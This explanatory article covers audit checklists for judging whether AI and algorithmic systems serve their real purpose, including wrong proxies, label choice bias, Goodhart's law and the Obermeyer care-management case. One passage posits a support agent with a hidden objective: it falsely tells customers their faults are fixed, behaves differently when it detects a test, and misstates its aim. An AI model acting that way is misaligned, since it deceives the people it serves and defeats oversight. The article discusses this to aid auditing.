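# Audit checklists for testing whether an AI system serves its purpose

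## What is an audit checklist, and when does an AI system miss its purpose?

An audit checklist is a fixed list of questions or requirements that an auditor works through, recording an answer and the evidence for each. Safety auditors rely on such lists, and over the past decade or so regulators, journalists, academics, law firms and consultancies have begun to audit AI systems. An auditor may want to know whether a system does the job people built or bought it to do, which it can fail to do even if it meets its whole specification.

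Suppose a broadband company buys an AI agent to answer customers who write in about faults. The contract requires the agent to close at least 80 per cent of tickets (records of individual customers' complaints) without passing them to a human. In its first month the agent receives 1,000 tickets and closes 850. It closes a ticket when the customer confirms a fix or has not replied for 24 hours, but many customers stop replying because the suggested steps did not help and they have given up. A week later, the company telephones all 850 customers and finds that only 500 have a working connection. The supplier has exceeded the contract's target, but the company wanted working connections, and the agent has provided them to only half of the customers who wrote in.

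The *purpose* of a system is the real-world result its owner wants it to achieve for specified people. The broadband agent's purpose is to get customers with a fault a working connection. A system's *intended use* is narrower, covering only the decisions, users and conditions the developer designed and tested it for. The broadband agent's intended use might be deciding whether a human needs to step in when home customers write in English about faults.

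Two more terms come from *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that run algorithms in health care. The *ideal target* is the quantity a system should predict or pursue to serve its purpose. The *actual target* is the quantity its developer built it to predict or pursue. In the broadband case, the ideal target is whether the fault is gone a week later, and the actual target is whether the ticket is closed. Ticket closure is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the ideal target.

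Using a proxy is not itself a fault, because a developer has to train an algorithm on a specific variable in a specific dataset. As Obermeyer and colleagues point out, no health dataset has a variable for future health needs, and no lender's dataset has one for creditworthiness. Ticket closure would be a good enough proxy for the broadband company if customers stopped responding only when their connections worked.

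### Four ways to fail

The broadband agent, as described, has the *wrong target*. Obermeyer and colleagues found the same problem in software that selects patients for extra care. The ideal target was patients' future health needs, but many developers trained their software to predict future health costs instead. Because of discrimination and barriers to access, Black patients who need care are less likely to get it, so less is spent on them and their costs understate their needs. The software predicted costs accurately for both Black and White patients, so it would have passed a routine accuracy check. The researchers call this *label choice bias*, which is error that arises because the actual target differs from the ideal one in a way that disadvantages some group. The broadband agent would also have this bias if, say, older customers gave up on the chat sooner than younger ones. Obermeyer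 and colleagues report that wrong targets are far more common than the other causes of bias they have met. Their judgement is based on their own casework, mostly in health care, so it is better evidence about hospitals and insurers than about AI systems in general.

Now suppose the company rewrites the contract and the developer retrains the agent on whether faults have gone after a week. The agent may still do badly for customers on old rural lines if few of them appear in the conversations it learned from. This is the *right target hit badly*. The *Playbook*'s example is the pulse oximeter, which shines light through the skin to estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. Blood oxygen is the right thing to estimate, but the devices performed poorly in Black patients, probably because developers had trained the algorithm mostly on White ones. Routine checks do help here, because an auditor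 can count who is in the training data and compare accuracy across groups.

A *sound system used for the wrong decision* fails in another way. Suppose the agent also accurately estimates how many engineer-hours each fault will take, so that the company can schedule visits. The sales department finds the estimates and starts refusing to renew the contracts of customers with expensive faults. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written with two other US bank regulators, warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies or misuses it. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, so it would not apply to the broadband agent even inside a bank, but an accurate estimate can be misused whatever type of model produced it. The regulators want a bank to consider fresh analysis when it extends a model beyond its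 original application.

Engineers know these patterns from older technology. Drawing on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, Mökander (2023) writes in *Auditing of AI* that most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or handling errors rather than from the failure of a technical component. An AI system with the wrong target has a flawed requirement, while putting a sound system in the wrong hands is a handling error.

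The last failure has no close counterpart in older machinery. A *hidden objective* is an aim that a model acquired in training without its developer intending it, and that the model does not disclose. For example, the contract might name the right target, and the developer might believe it has trained the agent to pursue it. But during training, human reviewers gave high marks to conversations in which the customer ended up sounding pleased. The agent learned to pursue pleased customers, so it tells people that their fault is fixed when it is not, except in conversations that look like tests. When asked about its aim, it repeats the wording of the contract. Unlike the wrong target in the original broadband contract, this aim does not appear in any document, because the developer does not know about it. Researchers who look for such aims have to study the model itself.

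Writers on AI use the word "misalignment" for all four failures, but evidence that would reveal one may not reveal another. An auditor who is told only that a system "might be misaligned" therefore doesn't know which evidence to look for.

### Audits and conformity

The word audit comes from the Latin for a hearing, and Mökander traces it to the official examination of spoken accounts in Roman times. Writers on AI have since used it much more broadly. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with the aim of holding someone accountable. This excludes a general study of fairness in hypothetical models, which has no named target, and a developer's own testing, which is not independent. A separate team in the same company can still carry out an audit if it is independent enough of the engineers.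 The *auditee* is the organisation, or part of one, whose system or conduct the auditor examines.

The result of an audit can depend on the expectations the system is tested against. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positives (people the tool wrongly marked as likely to reoffend) and found a disparity that disadvantaged Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending in each group. The two sides could reach opposite verdicts from the same data because they had not agreed on how the tool should treat the people it scored.

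ISO, the international federation of national standards bodies, defines auditing terms more formally in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). It defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which auditors gather objective evidence and judge how far it fulfils the *audit criteria*, the requirements they have chosen as their reference. An *internal* audit is one that an organisation carries out on itself or commissions on its own behalf. An *external* audit is carried out by an outside party with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer, or by an independent body, such as a certifier or a regulator.

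Birhane and colleagues distinguish internal from external auditors differently. They count an auditor as internal if it has any contract with the audit target, and as external only if it has none, as with a newspaper or a campaign group. A certification firm that the audit target hires and pays is therefore external under ISO's definition but internal under theirs. The meaning of "passed an external audit" depends on which definition is used, so knowing who paid the auditor helps a reader interpret the claim.

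*Conformity* is the fulfilment of a requirement. If the auditor uses the broadband contract as the criterion, the agent conforms because it reached 85 per cent against a required 80, and the 350 customers without a connection do not affect the result. ISO's definition of a requirement also includes unwritten expectations implied by custom, so an auditor could argue that any buyer of a support agent expects it to solve problems. The supplier would answer that the contract sets no measure of a solved problem, and in practice conformity usually means conformity with the written text. The EU's AI Act uses the word in this sense. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes how, for certain high-risk systems, an officially designated body examines the technical documents and the way the developer works, and decides whether the system complies with the Act's requirements.

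### Two kinds of checklist, two kinds of question

Pilots and surgical teams also use checklists, but to guide their own work. They confirm each item before take-off or the first cut, while they can still correct an omission. Whoever wrote the list has already decided what good work consists of, and the list guards against forgetting. An auditor uses a checklist to judge other people's work, and has to allow for the possibility that everyone followed their instructions and the instructions were wrong. Evidence that checklists reduce slips in the cockpit or the operating theatre therefore does not carry over to audits without further argument.

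Ward (2025), in *Strengths and weaknesses of the checklist approach to auditing*, distinguishes inspection checklists from audit checklists. An inspection checklist is used to verify that a single task meets specific requirements, mostly through yes-or-no questions. An audit checklist is used to judge whether a process is effective, and its questions invite follow-up. By this standard, many lists called audit checklists are inspection checklists.

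The phrasing of an item strongly affects what an audit finds. "Is there a purpose statement?" is a *closed* item. It is reasonable to check, since the Federal Reserve regards a clear statement of purpose as the usual start of effective model development. The broadband company has such a statement ("to improve the customer experience through fast resolution of tickets"), so the auditor ticks the box and moves on. "What decision does this change?" is an *open* question. The support manager has to think, and answers that it determines whether an engineer ever looks at the customer's line. That answer leads easily to asking what the agent would need to know to make that decision well, and then to noticing that a closed ticket is poor evidence of a repaired line.

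Closed items are quick to ask and easy to record, and Ward adds that uniform lists let auditors compare one audit with the next. He also warns that they encourage a tick-box mentality and make risks missing from the list harder to spot. Barham, in an article for auditors, complains of reports full of ticks with very little evidence behind them, and observes that even an open question often ends up as a tick. A closed item can still expose a problem if it forces a comparison. Asked "Is the quantity on which the agent is scored the same as the result the customer needs?", an honest auditor of the broadband agent has to answer no. The evidence the auditor must produce probably matters more than whether the question is open or closed.

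### Where the answers come from

Ward describes auditing as asking a question, receiving an answer and then seeking confirmation of it. For an AI system, the answer and its confirmation can come from three places.

An auditor can consult both documents and staff, and disagreements between them are often informative. In a worked example in the *Playbook*, an auditor asks the head of a population health team which variable the team's "risk engine" predicts. The team leader says that it predicts risk, but the developer's promotional material shows that its actual target is a patient's total medical costs over the next year. The auditor then asks what decision the tool informs, and learns that the team uses it to choose patients whose health is likely to get worse for a programme of extra help. That answer, which was not in the promotional material, gives the auditor the ideal target. Obermeyer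 and colleagues insist that a person has to do this work, since no basic check on the data will show that an algorithm has the wrong target.

Another is *the system's behaviour*, meaning what it does with inputs an auditor chooses. Mökander calls audits of behaviour technology-oriented and contrasts them with process-oriented audits, which look at how a company governs its work. A system can behave differently in a test than in use. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engine software cut pollution in laboratory tests but not on the road. They also give more innocent reasons, such as users changing their habits in response to the system or finding untested uses for it.

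The third source is *outcomes in the world*. Bank supervisors use the term *outcomes analysis* for comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. The broadband company did a crude version of this by telephone. Mökander wants future audits to combine the study of processes and technology with evidence of how systems affect people over time. The table applies all three sources to the broadband agent.

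| Failure | Documents and staff | The system's behaviour | Outcomes in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The contract names closed tickets; staff want working connections | Looks good in any test scored on closed tickets | Faults persist behind closed tickets |
| Right target hit badly | Few rural customers in the training data | Accuracy drops on rural faults | Rural faults persist more often than others |
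| Sound system, wrong decision | Sales staff describe a use that the design documents do not cover | Estimates stay accurate | Customers with costly faults lose their contracts |
| Hidden objective | Nothing amiss, because the developer does not know | May show, unless the agent behaves differently under test | Customers report false assurances; the cause stays unclear |

Few auditors can use every column. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's internal teams can usually inspect a model's internals and training data, while trusted third parties get partial access under controlled conditions. Outside researchers and campaign groups can typically only send inputs to the deployed system and read its outputs. Such a researcher might well catch the broadband agent closing a ticket too early, but could not know that the contract rewards it for doing so. Even insiders sometimes cannot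 see outcomes. The broadband company's ticket system recorded closures but not the state of the line afterwards, so somebody had to check by telephone.

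## Which audit questions reveal a gap between purpose and behaviour?

Outcome data takes time to collect, and many auditors start with none. They can still learn a lot by questioning the people who run the system, provided they ask in a sensible order and demand evidence for each answer. Eight questions cover most of what they need to know: what decision the system changes, who should benefit, what exactly it predicts, how far that differs from the ideal target, what its developer left out, how people act on the output, what has happened since deployment, and what finding would end its use.

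Most of these questions come from three works. The *Playbook*, by Obermeyer and colleagues, sets out four steps: list the algorithms, screen each one for bias, retrain or drop those that fail, and appoint a permanent team to keep checking. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) sketches a protocol for people deciding whether to build or use a predictive tool. It describes the protocol as a skeleton and leaves the detailed wording to later work with practitioners. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) offers a rubric of 27 questions that campaigners and journalists can put to a developer, with two to five questions for each of seven common shortcomings.

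All three works concern systems that make predictions about people. The broadband agent answers customers rather than scoring them, so its auditor has to ask what the developer rewarded it for. Audits of large language models need a further adjustment because one model can do hundreds of jobs. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, staff of the audit consultancy ORCAA advise auditing one use at a time, starting where the stakes are highest.

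Obermeyer and colleagues start with an inventory, because nobody can question a system that has not been listed. Their definition of an algorithm covers any quantitative information given to a decision-maker to inform a decision, and they suggest searching databases for variable names that contain words such as "score" or "risk". Staff often don't recognise their own tools as algorithms. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) reports that the officials who carried out Seattle's surveillance law considered none of the city's surveillance technologies algorithmic, although several used machine learning.

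### What decision does the system change, and who should benefit?

The auditor asks about the decision first because the ideal target depends on it. Obermeyer and colleagues compare two hospital tools that both rank patients by need. One selects people for an extra-help programme with few places, so giving a place to someone who does not need it denies one to someone who does. The other sets the order in which emergency patients get a quick first assessment. Because that assessment takes few resources and the medical team can always decide that a patient can wait, a false alarm does little harm, but a missed critical condition may do a great deal. An auditor therefore checks whether patients with the same score from the extra-help tool have the same needs, but looks above all at the cases the emergency tool misses.

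An answer such as "it helps us understand our population" should worry the auditor because it names no decision, and without one the auditor can't tell what would count as a mistake. The best evidence is a few recent cases in which staff show what they did with the output and what they would have done without it. If the two never differ, the system serves no purpose, even if it is accurate.

Coston and colleagues also want a description of the decisions made before and after the one under audit. Their running example is a child-welfare hotline, where a call worker decides whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. A neighbour or teacher has already decided to make the report, and someone else will later decide whether to offer the family services. A tool that helps the call worker can only learn from families that somebody chose to report.

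A written checklist can include some of these questions. In *Checklist for AI Auditing*, written for the European Data Protection Board, Galdon Clavell (2023) asks whether the organisation has defined thresholds for interpreting the results and named the contexts in which it advises against using the system. Both are yes-or-no questions, and an auditor learns more by asking what the threshold is and why the organisation chose it. If a hospital enrols patients with the top 2 per cent of scores because the programme has that many places, its threshold reflects its budget rather than patients' needs.

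The next question is who should benefit, and how. Trouble is likely if the only beneficiary anyone can name is the organisation that saves money, or if the answer is "everyone". ORCAA's staff use a grid called the Ethical Matrix, with a row for each group the system affects and a column for each concern. They fill it in by asking members of each group how the system could fail or succeed for them, and they colour a cell red if the group could suffer grave harm.

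ORCAA's staff illustrate the grid with Tessa, a wellness chatbot on the website of the US National Eating Disorders Association. The association took Tessa down in May 2023 after users posted screenshots in which it recommended a "safe daily calorie deficit". Many people could read that advice without harm, but it could deepen an eating disorder or trigger a relapse, so visitors with eating disorders need their own row. ORCAA's staff claim that an audit using their methods would have avoided the failure. They say this in hindsight, and their firm sells such audits, but the separate row does show what kind of advice a tester should try to provoke.

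The word "how" in the question also matters, because a person can be at high risk and have nothing to gain from help. Wang and colleagues imagine a student who is likely to drop out of college because she is about to move to another city. The college's model correctly marks her as high risk, but tutoring won't keep her enrolled, though it might keep a student who is struggling with the work. If the college wants to reduce drop-out through tutoring, its model should ideally predict how much difference tutoring would make to each student, and a drop-out risk score is a proxy for that. The auditor should ask for evidence that the help works, and for whom.

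### What does it predict, and what should it predict?

Developers and users tend to describe a system's target as a concept, such as risk, quality or engagement, but the auditor needs a variable, with its unit and the period it covers. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists choose targets, gives the "authenticity" of a student's writing as an example of a concept that needs a proxy. If the person answering cannot name the proxy, the auditor should ask the supplier for the definition of the target variable used to train the model. For a system trained by reward, the equivalent is the scoring rule or the instructions to the human reviewers.

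Wang and colleagues list what eight widely used systems predict, and some of the targets are surprising. Facebook's suicide-prediction tool predicts whether assessors *judged* someone to be at high risk of suicide, so it learns to reproduce their judgements, including their mistakes. Navigate, a tool that estimates which students will drop out, has a target that varies by college: one may use enrolment until the following autumn, and another graduation within four years. Velogica, which assesses applicants for life insurance, predicts death or the lapse of a policy, two outcomes with little in common except their effect on the insurer.

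Once the actual target is written down, the auditor can ask what the system should have predicted. People who have worked with a dataset for years often find it hard to think beyond its columns. Coston and colleagues have a good way round this, which is to ask what the respondent would ask an oracle who could answer anything about the future. A call worker on the child-welfare hotline might ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. That answer isn't in the agency's records, but they do show whether anyone reported the family again within six months and whether the agency removed the child from home within two years.

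The auditor then looks for places where the oracle's answer and the recorded one would differ. Someone may report a family again although the child is safe, and a child may suffer without anyone reporting it. Coston and colleagues add that, at the same level of true risk, repeat reports are more likely for poor families and families of colour. Removal from home is also a flawed target because the agency sees it only in cases it chose to investigate. Data can look complete and still contain this kind of gap. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the common practice of finding diabetic patients who need help by training a model on the whole population to predict who will have a high blood-sugar result. Untested patients have no high result on file, so the model treats them as healthy.

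The *Playbook* presents the comparison as a four-column table, which an organisation fills in for every algorithm on its list. Obermeyer and colleagues rate the risk of bias as high in all six of their examples.

| Algorithm and its use | Ideal target | Actual target | Why the risk of bias is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care management: choosing patients for extra services | Health needs that extra help could meet | Total cost of care | Black patients with the same needs have less spent on them |
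| Emergency Severity Index: triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating of urgency and the resources the patient will probably use | Resource use varies with race and insurance at the same level of urgency |
| No-show prediction: clinic scheduling | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment in the past | Some patients face more barriers to attending |
| Disease onset: preventive care | New disease | A diagnosis code on a bill | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital and the insurer |
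| 6-Clicks mobility score: where to discharge a patient | Inability to live at home without help | Physical mobility and daily activities | The same limited mobility is harder to live with on a low income |
| Kellgren-Lawrence grade: knee arthritis | Severity of the arthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees on an X-ray | Radiologists miss causes of pain that affect underserved groups |

In the no-show row, the clinic wants to know who will *choose* not to come, but its records show only who did not come. They do not distinguish a patient whose bus failed to arrive from one who forgot. If the clinic responds to a high score by double-booking the slot, a patient without a car will wait longer when she does arrive, which the clinic did not intend.

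To fill in the last column, the auditor needs to know how the data arise and should ask the people who produce them, such as nurses and billing clerks. It is not enough to answer that the two are highly correlated. Height and strength are also correlated, but in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that had set a minimum height and weight for guards. The prison system wanted strong guards and could have tested their strength, but it used a proxy that excluded women. Obermeyer and colleagues see the case as a legal parallel to label choice bias.

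### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

The same problem occurs in organisations. Management scholar Steven Kerr's 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, describes employers and institutions that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote lecturers for their research. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, who co-wrote the *Playbook*, adapted Kerr's title for a 2021 paper on algorithms, *On the Inequality of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, which the *Playbook* cites beneath its table.

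The economics are easiest to see with people, so suppose the broadband company employed human technicians before it bought the agent. In a day, a technician can make four careful repairs, all of which work, or send sixteen standard replies, three of which solve the problem. While everyone works carefully, the technicians who close the most tickets also repair the most lines, so a manager could reasonably take closures as a sign of good work. The company then introduces a bonus for each closed ticket. Sixteen replies now earn four times the bonus of four repairs, and a technician who responds to the bonus closes more tickets and repairs fewer lines. Wang and colleagues quote the usual summary of this effect, known as Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

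Ticket closures worked as a measure until the bonus was introduced. Health-care costs understated Black patients' needs before any algorithm existed, so a model could inherit the error without anyone gaming the measure. An auditor can use old records to detect a proxy that was always poor, but needs data from after a reward was introduced to detect the damage it has done.

AI systems can have both problems. A model that predicts cost reproduces any flaws in the cost figures. Reward training works like the bonus, because it reinforces whatever behaviour raises the score. A lecturer may teach well out of professional pride even if promotion depends on research, but nothing comparable makes a cost model track need.

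### Why ordinary accuracy tests miss a wrong target

A little notation shows exactly what an accuracy test leaves out. Let Y* be the ideal target, Y the actual target, S the system's score and G the group to which a person belongs. E[Y | S, G] is then the average value of Y among people in group G with score S. In an ordinary test of calibration, the auditor compares

E[Y | S, G]

across groups. The score passes if people with the same score have the same average Y whichever group they are in. In a purpose test, the auditor compares

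E[Y* | S, G]

instead. The two expressions differ by one asterisk, and they can give opposite verdicts.

Suppose a hospital spends $1,000 per unit of need on patients in group A but only $800 on patients in group B, who have more trouble getting appointments. If a model predicts every patient's cost perfectly, a patient with a predicted cost of $4,000 has four units of need in group A but five in group B.

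| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost (S) | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Actual cost (Y) | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Spending per unit of need | $1,000 | $800 |
| Need (Y*) | 4 units | 5 units |

The ordinary test shows no difference between the groups, because the cost is $4,000 in both. The purpose test shows that group B patients are a quarter sicker at the same score. If the hospital offers extra help to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $4,000, a group A patient with 4 units of need qualifies, but a sicker group B patient with 4.5 units does not, because their cost is only $3,600.

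A better statistical test on the cost data would not help. Suppose a second hospital spends $1,000 per unit of need on every patient, and its file contains the same scores (S), costs (Y) and group labels (G) as the first hospital's. At the second hospital, a patient in group B who costs $4,000 has 4 units of need, and the score treats both groups alike. Any test that uses only S, Y and G must return the same result for both hospitals, even though the score is biased only at the first. To tell them apart, the auditor needs some information about need itself (Y*).

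More data and a better model do not solve the problem either. If the auditor converts cost into units of need at group A's rate, so that $4,000 counts as 4 units for everyone, then

E[Y* | S, G] = E[Y | S, G] + E[Y* − Y | S, G].

For group A this gives 4 = 4 + 0, and for group B it gives 5 = 4 + 1. The model in the example already predicts cost perfectly, but the extra unit remains because it comes from how the hospital spends money. Hiding people's group from the model does not remove it. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the cost-prediction software they studied did not use race or income as an input but still reproduced the difference in spending between Black and White patients.

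Any analyst can run the purpose test by drawing a graph. The horizontal axis ranks patients by score, in tenths or hundredths. The vertical axis shows the average of the ideal target at each rank, with a separate line for each group and, if possible, bars for the margin of error. If the lines are apart, patients with the same score have different needs depending on their group. If the graph is unclear, the analyst can run a statistical test at the point where the decision changes, for example among the top 2 per cent who enter the programme.

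The slope matters too. Two flat lines that coincide would pass a test for bias between groups, but they would mean that patients with high scores need no more help than patients with low ones. An auditor who only compares groups will miss a target that fails everyone equally. The broadband company might see something similar if it plotted working connections against its agent's closure rate.

### If nobody can measure the ideal target, or agree on it

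A developer could fairly object that the purpose test requires a measure of health needs, which the hospital's data lacked. If the data had included one, the developer would have trained the model on it. The developer might add that people disagree about what health needs are, so the auditor is only replacing one debatable measure with another.

Obermeyer and colleagues argue that the auditor should use several measures and choose them with the decision in mind. To test the cost-prediction software, they compared patients with the same score, first by number of active chronic conditions, then by blood pressure and laboratory results for blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and red blood cells. Black patients were sicker than White patients on most of these measures, at most levels of the score. No single measure captures health, but the agreement among so many makes the result harder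 to dismiss.

The emergency department needed another approach because staff there had to decide who should see a doctor quickly. The team asked emergency physicians and experienced nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss. Doctors and data scientists then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory tests and outcomes that they could find in the hospital's records. Measured against the list, the existing triage index caught critical conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients.

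Using several measures helps only if they do not share a flaw. In the earlier example of two groups of patients with a predicted cost of $4,000, doctors might record only 80 per cent of group B's needs because its members visit less often. Group B's 5 units of need would then appear as 4 in the records, and the two lines on the graph would coincide, hiding the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this danger, since a patient has to see a doctor to receive a diagnosis. Coston and colleagues, drawing on research on measurement, also warn that a second measure may have the same limitations as the one being tested.

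A measure that someone else collects can therefore be useful. Coston and colleagues cite a study of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports to a Pennsylvania child-welfare hotline by the risk that the agency will later remove the child from home. The agency decides on removals, so its records could not show whether the score tracked real harm. The researchers instead compared the scores with hospital records and found that children with high scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury. Hospital records also have gaps, but they do not depend on the agency's decisions.

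The *Playbook*'s reply works better for a target that is hard to measure than for one that people dispute. Wang and colleagues mention a police force that wants to issue as many speeding tickets as possible while the public wants safer roads. No amount of data will settle which goal a traffic algorithm should pursue, and neither will concentrating on the decision of where to send patrol cars. But an auditor can run the test on each ideal target that anyone seriously proposes. If the system fails on all of them, the dispute does not affect the verdict. If it passes on one and fails on another, the auditor should report both results and say whose purpose the system serves.

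### What did the developer leave out?

Most decisions have several aims, but the questions so far have assumed a single ideal target. A call worker on the child-welfare hotline wants to protect children from both immediate danger and long-term neglect. A model trained on only one of these aims may do well in its own evaluation but badly in use. Coston and colleagues call this *omitted payoff bias*. Wang and colleagues give the example of a company that hires the applicants with the highest predicted sales. It may end up with staff who are rude to customers and coworkers, and its total sales may fall even though each new recruit sells well.

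The person who answers this question will often say that another team looks after the other goals. That may be true, and the auditor should ask to see how. The auditor can also list every benefit claimed in the document that justified the purchase, and mark which ones appear in the training target or the scoring rule. The broadband company's business case might list faster repairs, fewer repeat complaints and lower staff costs. If the contract covers only closed tickets, the auditor should measure those three benefits next.

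Developers can overlook harms as easily as goals, especially when the harms fall on other people. ORCAA's staff describe a payments company whose algorithm blocks suspicious transactions and freezes the customer's account. A false alarm is a serious problem for the customer but a moderate one for the company. Undetected fraud hurts the company, and honest customers are indifferent to it. If the company sets the threshold by its own losses, it will freeze too many accounts. The auditor should ask how much weight the developer gave each kind of error and whether anyone consulted the people harmed by it.

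Appeals are another cost that suppliers tend to forget. Wang and colleagues argue that a fair system must let people see the data about them, understand the decision and get someone to correct it. This takes staff time, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. They found that none of the eight systems they examined seemed to offer a satisfactory way to challenge a decision. When a supplier claims savings, the auditor can ask whether the figure includes the cost of hearing appeals, and how many people have won an appeal.

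### How do people act on the output?

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome that the model predicts. Wang and colleagues describe how an algorithm learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of returning to hospital. Their risk was lower only because doctors tended to send them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that sent them home because of their low scores would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

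Coston and colleagues find the same problem in child-welfare hotline screening. The call worker needs to know what will happen to a child if nobody investigates. But the records include many children whom the agency did investigate, and some of their families then received services and did better. A model trained on those outcomes without accounting for the services will rate such families as low-risk and recommend against investigating them. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes*, conclude that when predictions guide who gets what, a model should usually estimate the counterfactual outcome, meaning what would happen under a given decision, whether or not anyone made it.

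Wang and colleagues discuss an argument by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others that many policy problems need only a good prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and carrying one does not affect the weather. The distinction is sound, but Wang and colleagues report that they found no real problem in their analysis for which a prediction alone was enough to choose the best action. They set out to find flaws and concentrated on eight high-stakes systems, so simpler cases may exist elsewhere, but an auditor should expect the supplier to show that prediction alone is enough for a system's purpose. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, observe that developers design many automated decision systems to solve prediction problems, even though the people who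 buy them want to change something.

Organisations commonly answer, often honestly, that their staff use their own judgement, but an auditor learns little from this without a record of what staff did at each level of the score and how often they overrode it. Ideally the organisation would also compare outcomes for similar people who did and did not receive the intervention. Wang and colleagues admit that this can take years, since a lender has to wait to see who repays. Without such a comparison, a supplier cannot claim that its system improves outcomes, even if it can claim to predict them well.

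People may also change their answers or behaviour to improve the score a system gives them. COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, relies partly on a questionnaire that asks defendants whether they agree that some people need rough treatment to send them a message. Defendants can easily guess which answer will help their score. Some scores create incentives that do more harm than cheating. Officials once considered allocating donor kidneys by how many years of life each patient would gain from a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to receive one, so the score would have discouraged people from looking after their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal failed. An auditor can ask what a well-informed person would do to get a better score, and whether doing it would make the desired result more likely.

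A correct output can still do harm, depending on how the recipient uses it. Katell and colleagues designed their questions for community groups to ask public officials, and the questions separate the ways a system can fail from the ways it can discriminate while working properly. For example, a police camera that reads number plates may confuse plates from different states, an error engineers can fix. It may also correctly identify cars whose owners have unpaid parking tickets. In some cities those owners are disproportionately poor and Black, so better plate recognition would make the discrimination worse.

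### What has happened since, and what finding would stop its use?

A system that served its purpose at deployment may later stop doing so. Coston and colleagues imagine a state extending its child abuse reporting law to cover teachers and sports coaches. The hotline then gets more calls, of a kind absent from the model's training data. Obermeyer and colleagues mention hospitals that buy new imaging equipment or start using a tool for adults on children. An auditor should ask for a list of such changes since deployment and the date of the last test after each one.

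Even without a change, performance in use can fall well short of the supplier's figures. In 2017 Epic, a US health software company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Wang and colleagues report that hundreds of US hospitals deployed the tool before a 2021 study measured its AUC at 0.63. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

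The sepsis study showed that the tool was poor at its own task, but an auditor of purpose also has to check whether doing the task well would serve the purpose. "Accuracy has been stable" usually means accuracy on the actual target, which the broadband agent could maintain for years. Obermeyer and colleagues want organisations to record performance on both the actual and the ideal target, overall and for underserved groups, and to give staff a way to report concerns without fear of reprisal. The most useful single document is the graph of scores against the ideal target, redrawn from this year's records. A lack of complaints proves little if the people whom the system fails tend to give up, as the broadband customers did.

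The last question is what finding would make the organisation stop using the system. The organisation should answer with a number and write it down before seeing any results, because afterwards almost any figure can seem tolerable. ORCAA's staff mention the four-fifths rule from US employment practice, which treats a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's. They also describe draft Colorado rules for life insurers. An insurer that finds a significant and substantial racial difference in refusals or prices, after allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use, has to investigate further and may have to correct it. The broadband company could decide that the agent may no longer close tickets on its own if, for two months running, fewer than 700 in every 1,000 customers have a working connection a week after writing in.

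"We would retrain it" is a reasonable first response, and Obermeyer and colleagues also put retraining on a better target first. If that is impossible, they suggest finding or collecting new data, and if that fails too, suspending or dropping the algorithm. An organisation that can describe only retraining has not really considered stopping. The auditor should ask who has the authority to switch the system off and whether that person has ever done so.

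Checklists tend to be weakest at testing whether a system should exist at all. Coston and colleagues complain that many of them in effect have the team confirm that it has completed every step before release, which takes the release for granted. They would rather ask whether an algorithm is appropriate in the setting at all. Galdon Clavell concedes that any audit of an existing system has the same limitation, since it does not prompt anyone to consider whether the system should exist. Wang and colleagues go furthest. If a system uses machine learning to predict individuals' futures and makes decisions about them based on those predictions, they would presume it illegitimate until its developer answers the objections. They would demand less of a travel agency that predicts who might like a holiday than of a court that detains people before trial.

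Their presumption makes most sense when there is a better option to return to. They suggest simple published rules, or a lottery among those who meet a minimum standard, but accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, would cause other serious harm. An organisation therefore needs to plan what will replace the system before it sets the threshold for stopping. The eating disorders association closed its helpline and laid off the five paid employees who staffed it in the same month that it withdrew Tessa, the chatbot meant to replace them.

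## What have such questions found in real systems?

Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan exposed the hospital software that predicted costs instead of needs in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, 2019). The case is old, with data from 2013 to 2015, but it is still worth studying closely because the researchers questioned the software's target, tested a repair, and published figures for each step.

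### A care-management algorithm in the United States

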